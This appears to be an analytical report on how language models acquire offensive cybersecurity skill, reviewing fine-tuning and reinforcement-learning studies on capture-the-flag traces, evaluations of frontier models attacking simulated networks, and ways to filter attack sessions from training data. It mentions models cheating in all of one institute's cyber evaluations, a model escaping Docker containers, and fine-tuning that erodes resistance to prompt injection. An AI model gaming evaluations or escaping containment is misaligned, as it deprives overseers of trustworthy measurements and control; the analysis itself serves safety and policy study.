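
Players in capture-the-flag contests often publish write-ups explaining how they solved the tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 of these write-ups into traces without running any of the original programs. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 played a contestant. Another copy, which had the write-up, played the computer, inventing the output of each command and sometimes adding a hint. The researchers kept the 9,464 traces that ended with the correct hidden string and passed other quality checks.

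The team then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and tested them on 323 tasks from other contests. There were 91 tasks at high-school level, 192 at university level and 40 at professional level, the last group from Cybench. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 71 tasks before training and 108 afterwards, a rise from 22.0 to 33.4 per cent. It solved 15 more high-school tasks, 17 more university tasks and 5 more professional ones. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 20.1 to 29.1 per cent.

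*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used challenges that actually ran. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder worked on 658 of them and produced 1,006 successful traces, which the team cut to 486 by keeping at most two per challenge. Training on these raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0 to 31.9 per cent, most of the Cyber-Zero gain with about a twentieth as many traces. The two smaller models gained 5.6 points each, a little over half of their gains from Cyber-Zero. Real program output may teach more than invented output, but the two projects also used different challenges and teacher models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

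Training on very small amounts of data sometimes brought no improvement. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8 per cent after training on 100 CTF-Dojo traces, solving one task fewer than before. After training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it scored 58.2 per cent on the high-school tasks, slightly below its starting score of 60.4 per cent. Training on all the challenges raised its score to 73.6 per cent.

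Both projects drew on human expertise, although no person took part in the sessions. CTF-Dojo tested giving models matching write-ups as hints, and the average number of challenges solved across six models rose from 168 to 217. The hints were removed from the traces before training, so the new model had to learn to solve challenges without them. A developer would be doing much the same by cutting the analyst's correction from the password session and keeping the working script.

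### Pentest-R1 and the role of imitation

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divided more than 500 human-written walkthroughs from training sites such as Hack The Box and VulnHub into about 14,000 steps. Each step contained a thought, a command and the result. The commands and results came from the walkthroughs, but another AI model wrote the thoughts afterwards, and people checked them.

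The team trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in several ways. In imitation training, the model learned to reproduce the expert's steps. In offline reinforcement learning, it proposed its own next step and received a larger reward the closer its command was to the expert's. In online reinforcement learning, it worked in a live practice environment and was rewarded mainly for finding the hidden string. In the table, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

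| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved, of 33 | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation only | 1 | 3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning only | 3 | 5 |
| Online reinforcement learning only | 3 | 4 |
| Offline, then online | 8 | 6 |

In the CAI Dataset paper, Mayoral-Vilches reports the eight AutoPenBench tasks as a score of 24.2 per cent. He reports the individual scores correctly but misdescribes the full model. He says that it began with imitation, that this was a prerequisite for the later stages, and that it contributed 15.1 percentage points on AutoPenBench. In the original results, the full model has no imitation stage, and the 15.1 points are the difference between using both stages of reinforcement learning (24.2 per cent) and using only one (9.1 per cent).

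Pentest-R1 can't show whether imitation would have helped prepare the model for later practice, because none of the five versions combined the two. It does suggest that recorded expert work can help when training rewards a model for making choices close to the expert's. The evidence is thin, though, because the offline stage alone helped the model complete only two more tasks on each test.

Adding live practice produced the larger gain. On AutoPenBench, the model finished three tasks after offline training alone and eight after offline training plus live practice. It completed almost the same share of intermediate steps in both cases (33.8 and 33.4 per cent), so practice may have helped it carry an attack through to the end.

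Mayoral-Vilches attributes the failure of imitation partly to the data's format, which separated thoughts and commands from the normal layout of a conversation. The thoughts may also have been poor teaching material, because a model that already has the expert's next command can write a plausible reason for it without showing how anyone would have found the command.

### Which traces are worth copying

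Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They studied privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer gains full control of it. A teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did this on randomly varied practice machines, in some runs with the solution and in others with only the information the student model would have. The team then fine-tuned the student, a 4-billion-parameter model called Qwen3 4B, on 2,000 traces of each kind.

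The student did better when it trained on traces from the teacher without the solution. When those traces included the teacher's full reasoning, the student broke into 73.2 per cent of new practice machines, compared with 65.2 per cent when the teacher had the solution. Normann and colleagues think the unaided traces helped more because they showed the teacher exploring and recovering from mistakes. Removing the reasoning from the unaided traces lowered the result to 56.4 per cent.

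If this holds elsewhere, an ordinary working session that includes dead ends could be better training material than a polished solution. But the record has to include the reasoning. A provider that runs the model has the model's reasoning, but analysts often type a command or correction without explaining theirs.

On a separate set of 12 scenarios, each run ten times, Qwen3 4B succeeded in 40.8 per cent of runs before training and 79.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the best traces. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 93.3 per cent. These figures count only successes within the first 20 model responses of a run. Training cost an estimated $121, which an individual could afford. Mayoral-Vilches gives 1,000 traces and a final score of 95.8 per cent for this project, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

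### Practice without recorded sessions

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) generated 5,000 cryptography puzzles, named Random-Crypto, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the easy ones by reinforcement learning. They used no recorded sessions. After training without hints, the model solved 88 per cent of the test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts.

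The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's text gives the starting score as 35 per cent, while the improvements in its results table imply 10 per cent. The table's scores after training are for easy puzzles, but 10 per cent matches the untrained model's score on the full test set. The gain from 10 per cent may therefore compare scores on two different sets of puzzles.

Part of the improvement came from using tools properly. Early in training, the model often wrote a working program and then made up an answer before the program ran. Training reduced these mistakes, and the share of answers in the required format rose from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent. The model remained unreliable, solving only 24 per cent of the test puzzles in at least five of eight attempts.

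| Study | Base model | Training material and method | Test | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3 32B | 9,464 simulated traces; fine-tuning | 323 capture-the-flag tasks | 22.0% → 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3 32B | 486 traces from running challenges; fine-tuning | The same 323 tasks | 22.0% → 31.9% |
| Kong and colleagues, Pentest-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | About 14,000 steps from human walkthroughs, then live practice; reinforcement learning | 33 AutoPenBench tasks, three attempts each | 3.0% → 24.2% |
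| Normann and colleagues, PrivEsc-LLM | Qwen3 4B | 2,000 traces, then live practice; fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 120 runs on 12 scenarios | 40.8% → 93.3% |
| Muzsai and colleagues, Random-Crypto | Llama 3.1 8B | Generated puzzles; reinforcement learning | Cryptography puzzles, eight attempts each | 35% or 10% → 88% |

The rows can't be ranked against one another, since the tests differ in difficulty and in how many attempts they allow.

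### Transfer to unfamiliar attacks

Normann and colleagues deliberately trained their model without examples of escaping from a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. The model succeeded in every run of the other 11 attack scenarios but escaped the container in only 2 of 10 runs. It usually gained control inside a new container and then failed to reach the machine outside. Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model, escaped in all 10 runs without the special training.

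Too much reinforcement learning also made the model worse on machines it had not encountered, though its success on the training machines stayed high. Success on new machines fell most when the model earned a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, from a peak of 90 per cent to 75 per cent at the end of training. With the bonus, it often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work.

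The Random-Crypto gains transferred only weakly to picoCTF, a broader set of 120 security tasks. The model's score there rose by 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on whether its training had included hints. But 95 of those tasks included files that the agent could not handle well, which left little room for improvement.

Cyber-Zero is better evidence of transfer, because its models improved on tasks from contests excluded from the training data. Those tasks still belong to familiar categories, such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Web testing sessions might therefore help a later model test other websites but not help it much in attacking industrial equipment.

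### Dependence on one tool format

A model trained on traces may learn the conventions of a particular program along with offensive skill. In both of their projects, Zhuo and colleagues trained and tested their models with essentially the same agent software, so some of the gains may have come from learning its commands and layout.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of dependence with PIPE, a method that renames the actions available to a model but leaves the tasks, the action descriptions and the actions' effects unchanged. One set of new names had meanings similar to the originals, and another consisted of meaningless symbols. A model that had learned what the actions did should have coped with either set.

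Some models did very badly when the actions in an exercise were renamed. AgentLM-14B, trained on traces that included an online shopping exercise, scored 61.2 points on that exercise with the original action names, 4.4 with similar names and 3.1 with symbols. Models trained this way could keep writing "click" after that action was renamed "press", even when error messages listed the valid names.

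The effect of the new names varied a lot. Qwen3-8B rose from 10.8 to 86.4 points on a shopping exercise after training, and it still scored 80.4 and 84.7 with the new names. In a simulated science laboratory, it gained 26 points with the original names but only about 12 and 9 with the new ones. None of the 16 environments in the study involved offensive security.

Cyber-Zero reports that SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model trained for software engineering, solved none of 323 security tasks because it could not follow the instructions properly. After fine-tuning on the Cyber-Zero traces, it solved 16.7 per cent. A related 7-billion-parameter model without the software-engineering training rose from 10.8 to 16.8 per cent with the same traces. Most of the first model's apparent gain was therefore probably a recovery of ordinary abilities, such as following instructions.

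This problem may be smaller for a large provider, because its sessions come from many different tools. Common security programs also have the same names wherever they run. Data from a single agent program is riskier. Mayoral-Vilches warns users of the CAI Dataset about the PIPE result, but adds that the newer logs come from several programs.

### Loss of safety behaviour

Security training can also weaken a model's defences against misuse. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 pairs of cybersecurity instructions and responses. The pairs were single exchanges, not session traces, and the team deliberately included malicious material such as malware code and phishing campaigns alongside harmless lessons.

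The team tested the models with hostile prompts and scored each from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Every model became less secure in all ten categories. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15 against prompt injection, in which someone writes text to make a model ignore its instructions.

The same model's score on CyberMetric, a 10,000-question test of security knowledge, rose from 71.25 to 88.50 per cent. This doesn't show that it became better at attacks, since answering questions about an exploit is much easier than making one work. The gains in knowledge are also less certain than the paper's table suggests, because the team changed how it extracted answers while developing the test, and the text gives Llama 3 8B a baseline of 81.25 per cent where the table gives 38.75.

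ElZemity and colleagues could not determine how much of the safety loss came from the malicious examples. Fine-tuning on harmless security lessons might have reduced safety less. Mayoral-Vilches presents the fall from 0.95 to 0.15 as a weakness of synthetic data compared with data from real users, but ElZemity and colleagues did not test real users' sessions.

A provider might restore some of the lost behaviour by adding safety training after using such data. Safeguards also affected the Random-Crypto skill tests, where content moderation often interrupted OpenAI's o3 model and lowered its score.

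### From small models to deployed products

The models in these experiments had a lot of room to improve. But Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 of Normann and colleagues' runs, so extra training could not have raised its score there. It might still learn from harder sessions, but that test couldn't measure the improvement.

The small models also usually learned from a more capable one. Someone training a leading model may have no better model to copy, so new skill would have to come from people, practice or both. Cyber-Zero provides weak evidence that human knowledge can help a model outperform its teacher. Its 32-billion-parameter student solved 108 of the 323 tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which had played both roles in the simulated sessions, solved about 98.

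Training also has to improve a model more than better agent software would. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested five techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as supplying reference material or having the model review its own progress. The self-review techniques helped most. The models had more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them, so an expert's judgement about where to look could be the most useful part of a session. But if a product's software already prompts the model to review its progress, traces that demonstrate the same habit may add little.

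The researchers also had unusually clean training data. In Cyber-Zero, CTF-Dojo and PrivEsc-LLM, an automatic check could confirm each success, and they discarded the failures before fine-tuning. A provider's security sessions would include abandoned investigations, wrong conclusions that nobody noticed and long stretches of routine scanning. As with reinforcement learning on user reactions, a user's satisfaction is weaker evidence of success than a working exploit.

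None of these five skill experiments used recorded sessions of people working with an AI model. The walkthroughs in Pentest-R1 come closest, but people wrote them for readers after solving the task. It is still unknown whether corrections typed in the middle of a job would work as well.

### An illustrative example of dilution

Security sessions would also make up a small part of a provider's data. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider fine-tunes a model on 2 million user sessions, of which 1 per cent, or 20,000, involve security work. If one in ten of those contains a technique the model could usefully learn, the data would include 2,000 useful traces, as many as Normann and colleagues used for fine-tuning, mixed with 1,998,000 other sessions.

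| | Small experiment | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Useful security traces | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All traces | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Useful share | 100% | 0.1% |
| Traces per batch | 16 | 1,024 |
| Batches in one pass | 125 | About 1,953 |
| Useful traces per batch | 16 | About 1 |

It would be natural to conclude that the provider gets a thousandth of the effect, but training does not work that way. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the model processes a batch of traces and then takes one step based on their average. Over one pass through the data, the useful security traces together change the model's weights by roughly

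Δθ ≈ −(η / B) Σ ∇ℓ_i

- Δθ is the change in the weights that comes from these traces.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.
- B is the number of traces in a batch.
- ℓ_i is the model's error on useful security trace i, and ∇ℓ_i is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase that error fastest.
- Σ means the sum over all 2,000 useful traces.

The total number of sessions doesn't appear in the formula. Adding unrelated sessions means more batches, but the model still trains on each security trace. Batch size does matter, because at the same learning rate, a trace in a batch of 1,024 has 1/64 of the effect it would have in a batch of 16. Developers often use a higher learning rate with larger batches, which would make up some of the difference.

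This calculation leaves out the effect of the other sessions on the same weights. Debugging sessions might strengthen the skill, while unrelated work might partly overwrite it. The 18,000 less useful security sessions might also teach bad habits. The final effect could be far smaller than the effect seen in the small-model experiments, or fairly close to it. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of security traces but did not mix them with large amounts of unrelated work, so we can't tell from their results which is more likely.

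A developer could also reverse the dilution on purpose by repeating the 2,000 useful traces many times, or by saving them for a final round of training with little else in it. The effect on the model could then be very different, even though the total number of user sessions would be the same.

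## How much offensive skill comes from general training

In the dilution example, 99 per cent of the sessions had nothing to do with security. A model might learn to attack software from those sessions and from general training in programming and reasoning, even if its developer discarded every security session. Including the security sessions would then make little difference to the model's offensive skill, however much expertise they contained.

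### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's offensive skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write. They add that the same improvements made the model better at patching software.

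There is little doubt that Mythos Preview has offensive skill. Carlini's team had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to write working exploits for flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. In another test, the team ran each model on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

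Users did not need security expertise either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

These results can't confirm Anthropic's explanation, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ in many ways. Anthropic's wording is also ambiguous, because a developer could truthfully deny explicitly training a skill even if the training data included thousands of exploits, provided it had not set out to teach exploitation. Anthropic's published list of training sources doesn't resolve this, because it includes "private datasets" without defining them. A news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reports that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

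### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, included capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per run.

The other was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower",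 which focuses on industrial equipment.

The ranges had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model did better, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Whatever Anthropic changed between the two versions had a large effect without a new model release, and such a change could in principle involve almost any kind of data.

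By December 2026, OpenAI's models had gone well beyond this. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated computing cost of $50. It also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals did not lower their results.

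Success rates like these call for some caution because the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Success rates also don't show where a skill came from, and the speed of improvement is a better clue to that.

Evaluators often measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering. Both skills would grow at about the same rate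 if general improvement drives them, but also if developers trained hard on both.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model's general gains were also above the earlier trend. This fits the company's account, whereas a jump confined to security would have suggested that Anthropic had done something specific to security.

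### What debugging and attacking have in common

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found shows why general programming skill could carry over to offensive work. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the frame. Each entry can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg starts by filling the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices can go past 65,535, but ordinary videos use only a handful of slices per frame and never reach it. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes outside the memory it should use, and crashes.

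A programmer trying to fix this crash would have to understand the code, suspect that two numbers can collide, build a strange video to test the suspicion, and keep looking after ordinary videos had played without trouble. An attacker would have to do the same. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar process in which the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about flaws, runs the program to check them, and adds debugging code where that helps.

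After the crash, the programmer adds a check, but the attacker still has to turn a stray write to memory into control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues think that would be difficult with the FFmpeg flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years.

A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real, but was almost useless at exploiting them. The overlap with debugging therefore explains skill at finding flaws better than it explains skill at building working attacks.

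Epoch AI draws the same distinction. It finds that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in exploiting flaws but is less sure about its advance in discovering them. Companies using the model reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had funded the search with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited library that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

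General improvement could still produce a sudden jump in exploitation skill, because an exploit needs many steps to work in a row. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of 20 independent steps, its chance of completing them all is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). If it learns to notice when a step has failed and try it once more, its chance at each step rises to 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²), and its chance of completing all 20 rises to about 44 per cent. The model could learn to check its work and retry from any long programming task, without learning anything new about exploits. Real steps aren't independent, and some can't be repeated, so the gain may be smaller.

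### Public exploits and purpose-built tasks

General training includes security material, since a model trained on the public internet has probably processed many published write-ups, patches and working exploits.

Memory of published attacks can't explain all of a model's offensive skill, though. The flaws Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg and other programs were previously unknown, so it can't have recalled them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all first reported after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. It successfully reproduced the theft in all 12 cases in simulation.

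They also describe an exploit the model wrote for a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once privately discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique. This is evidence against copying, but the model could still have learned simpler methods from published exploits and write-ups and combined them.

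Developers can also build security tasks from old flaws, which are plentiful. ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google researchers, contains 898 patched vulnerabilities. For each, the model receives the vulnerable program and a description of the flaw. It has to run code that the program should not allow, then retrieve a freshly generated hidden string. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw 157 times, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Cheng and colleagues use the benchmark to measure skill, but developers could also train models on similar tasks without any data from users.

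A model can produce its own records of successful bug hunting. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, the model ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, searches the promising ones, and then checks its reports in a separate run. For memory errors, a standard tool confirms whether a crash is real. This process found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic presents the work as a way to get software fixed, but the records could also be used as training data.

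Competitors' progress also suggests that a model can gain offensive skill without a private store of security sessions. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro had cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. This is weak evidence, since DeepSeek could have trained on its own users' sessions or on stronger models' outputs.

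### What the developers say about deliberate training

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for offensive skills. That statement doesn't rule out exposure to security material, and it doesn't automatically apply to later models.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.4-Cyber added new capabilities, which suggests deliberate work on security skill and not only general training. Some of the difference between it and GPT-5.4 could instead come from fewer refusals, which would let customers use skills that GPT-5.4 already had.

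OpenAI describes training its newer Astra models to refuse to help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This training doesn't teach a model to carry out attacks, and it doesn't explain why Astra could solve Zero Energy when Sol could not. It is not established whether OpenAI also rewarded Astra for completing security tasks.

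The name Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber suggests a specialised model, but it doesn't show whether Google trained the model on purpose-built tasks or customers' sessions, or only gave it different safeguards. Alias Robotics discloses more about its training, listing capture-the-flag challenges and exploit databases among its sources.

### A flywheel without security customers

Anthropic's explanation is also compatible with usage data contributing to offensive skill. If a model's offensive skill comes from better coding, and it codes better partly because its developer trained it on users' programming sessions, then those sessions contributed to its offensive skill.

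Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that a photo program crashes on some scanned images. The model checks the files for damage and finds none. The programmer replies, "It only happens when the image is wider than 65,535 pixels." The model traces the width through the code, finds that the program stores it in a field too small to hold it, and adds a check. The tests pass and the programmer keeps the edit.

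Nobody in this session mentioned security, and a classifier would probably label it as ordinary debugging. But the session shows how unusual input can break a program's assumptions about memory, much as in the FFmpeg case. It also includes an expert's correction and a clear sign of success, which many security sessions lack.

Such sessions could matter more in total than the security sessions do. The dilution example had 2,000 useful security sessions and 1.98 million non-security sessions. Suppose that 5 per cent of the non-security sessions, or 99,000, involve tracing a crash to its cause, and that a model learns a twentieth as much about finding vulnerabilities from each of them as from a useful security session. Together they would be equivalent to 4,950 useful security sessions, more than twice the 2,000 in the example. The figures are invented, but they show how a developer could lose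 every security customer and still keep most of what usage data adds to a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities.

Grok 4.5 may be the closest real example, though Cursor, which supplied coding data for the model, has not linked that data to the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Mythos Preview fits this account less well because Anthropic's description of its training data doesn't mention users' sessions.

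A software-engineering model failed every Cyber-Zero task, but this is only weak evidence against skill transferring from general training to offensive work, because the model's trouble was with following instructions.

### Where security sessions could still add something

The calculation for a 20-step exploit can also show how a small amount of data from rare experts could have a large effect, if it teaches the step where the model usually fails. Suppose a model completes each of 19 steps 98 per cent of the time, but the remaining step only 10 per cent of the time because it requires unusual knowledge. It will complete the whole exploit in about 7 per cent of its attempts. If a few expert sessions raise its success at that one step to 50 per cent, it will complete the exploit in about 34 per cent.

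The strongest models still fail at some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite. Those challenges may need knowledge that general training doesn't provide, or they may only need more time and computing power.

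Knowledge could be scarce in some areas, such as unusual file formats. A manufacturer may never publish the format its equipment uses, and an analyst's session might be the only detailed record of someone working it out. Knowing that format would help with few other targets, but the analyst's way of testing guesses could be useful more widely. Models can learn some of this method through practice, as Composer did when it worked out the format of a leftover cache file.

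Embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as routers and pumps, are harder to practise on. A wrong command can freeze the device until someone restarts it by hand, so a developer can't easily run thousands of attempts on real hardware. Sessions with such devices record how they actually behaved. But a model can do poorly on industrial tests for reasons other than lacking this knowledge. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before it needed any knowledge of industrial equipment.

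Usage data could also teach a model how to work against active defenders. In a real penetration test, the client's security staff may notice the tester, block an account or disconnect a machine. A trace of that work could show which action alerted the staff and how the tester adapted. The AI Security Institute plans to add monitoring and live responses to its ranges, and developers could build similar environments for training. Until simulated defenders behave like real ones, traces of real tests would contain information that a model can't get by practising alone.

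Ordinary failures are less rare. Another AI model produced the traces of exploration and recovery that helped Normann and colleagues' small model, so a developer can easily generate examples of mistakes. A person's session adds more when the failure depends on something a simulation leaves out, such as an undocumented setting or a faulty device.

Experts' corrections may be the most valuable part of usage data, but developers can also pay for them. Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's vulnerability reports before sending them to software maintainers. Carlini and colleagues report that in 198 reviews, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89 per cent of the time and were within one level 98 per cent of the time. If the contractors saw the model's rating first, that may have influenced theirs. Even so, the model seems to need little help rating severity.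 Corrections would add more in cases like curl, where the maintainers could explain why four plausible reports were wrong.

Experts can also be wrong. Lee and the other exploit author had rejected the plan that Mythos Preview later used successfully against V8. If either had been supervising the session and told the model to try something simpler, training on that correction would have taught the next model to abandon an approach that worked.

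## Filtering offensive sessions out of training data

A developer can limit what a model learns from security sessions by removing them before training. But even a good filter misses some sessions, and the model may learn much the same skill from ordinary programming. Experiments with biology texts show that filtering can keep facts out of a model. Hacking skill is probably harder to keep out, because it depends less on facts and overlaps more with other work on code.

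### Secrets and skill

Removing the secrets from a session does not remove the offensive skill it demonstrates. Suppose a penetration tester finds a password in a backup server's settings file and tries it on the payroll server, where it works because the staff used the same password for both. A privacy filter can replace the client's name, the server addresses and the password with placeholders, but the session still shows that backup settings are a good place to look for passwords and that a password from one machine may open another.

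Credentials appeared in under 1 per cent of the CAI Dataset's sessions, so a developer could clean up all of those sessions and leave nearly all the attack techniques in place. Removing the attack sessions wouldn't remove all the credentials either, since ordinary debugging sessions can also contain them. Users therefore can't tell from a developer's promise to remove personal information whether it also removes attack techniques.

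### How a filter works

A developer has to choose how much text to classify at once. In the password example, the user's correction about every fourth character looks harmless by itself, so a filter that classified each message separately would keep it. Classifying the whole session gives the filter more context, but a session can contain hours of ordinary programming and one short exploit, and dropping the session discards the ordinary programming along with the exploit.

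A developer that drops every session containing a flagged message can lose most of its harmless sessions. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless log entries and its errors are independent, the developer would keep only about 30 per cent (0.99¹¹⁹) of harmless sessions with 119 entries, the average length in AgentLogs. It would also have to remove the repeated history from the logs before filtering them.

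The classifier can be a list of keywords or a trained model. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) observes that keyword matching removes specific facts more easily, while trained classifiers can remove abstract concepts. Keywords work poorly for security sessions because "injection" is also an ordinary programming term, and a session spent turning a crash into a working attack might never include the word "exploit".

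Developers already have tools for finding security text. *RedSage* (2026) describes a classifier, built on a small language model called ModernBERT, that picks cybersecurity documents out of a large collection of web text. *RedSage* uses it to gather training data for a security model, but another developer could use the same kind of classifier to remove such documents. That classifier would have to distinguish attacks from other security content, since one that only recognises the topic would also flag advice on choosing a password.

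A classifier usually scores each session by how likely it is to be offensive, and the developer acts on sessions that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more ordinary work.

The developer then has several options for a flagged session. Dropping it is the simplest. Masking or down-weighting keeps the session but changes how much the model learns from parts of it. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer can add a weight wₜ for each token to the formula given earlier and train the model to raise

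Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token with a weight of 1 has its full effect on training, a weight of 0 masks it, and anything in between reduces its effect. Masked tokens can still serve as context for later ones. If a developer masks an exploit but not the report that follows, the model still learns to explain why the exploit worked.

A developer can also reserve flagged sessions for training safeguards. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers for Claude Opus 5 on exchanges that broke its rules, then added attacks its automated testers had generated.

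After filtering, someone has to check samples of both the removed and the kept sessions. The kept sessions are harder to check because missed attacks are rare among them.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 20,000 are offensive. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the offensive sessions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980,000. It removes 19,000 offensive sessions and 49,000 others, and leaves 1,000 offensive ones in the data. Although the filter classifies 95 per cent of sessions correctly, about 72 per cent of those it removes are ordinary work.

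The developer could lower the threshold, or use two classifiers and remove only the sessions that both flag. In the table, the lower threshold catches 99 per cent of offensive sessions but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. In the two-stage filter, a broad first classifier catches 98 per cent of offensive sessions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The second classifier runs only on the flagged sessions, where it catches 97 per cent of the offensive ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

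| Filter | Offensive sessions removed | Other sessions removed | Offensive sessions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19,000 | 49,000 | 1,000 |
| Lower threshold | 19,800 | 196,000 | 200 |
| Two stages | About 19,010 | 4,900 | About 990 |

With these invented figures, the second stage saves about 44,000 ordinary sessions while leaving the number of attacks that get through roughly unchanged. In practice, it would save fewer if both classifiers often made the same mistakes.

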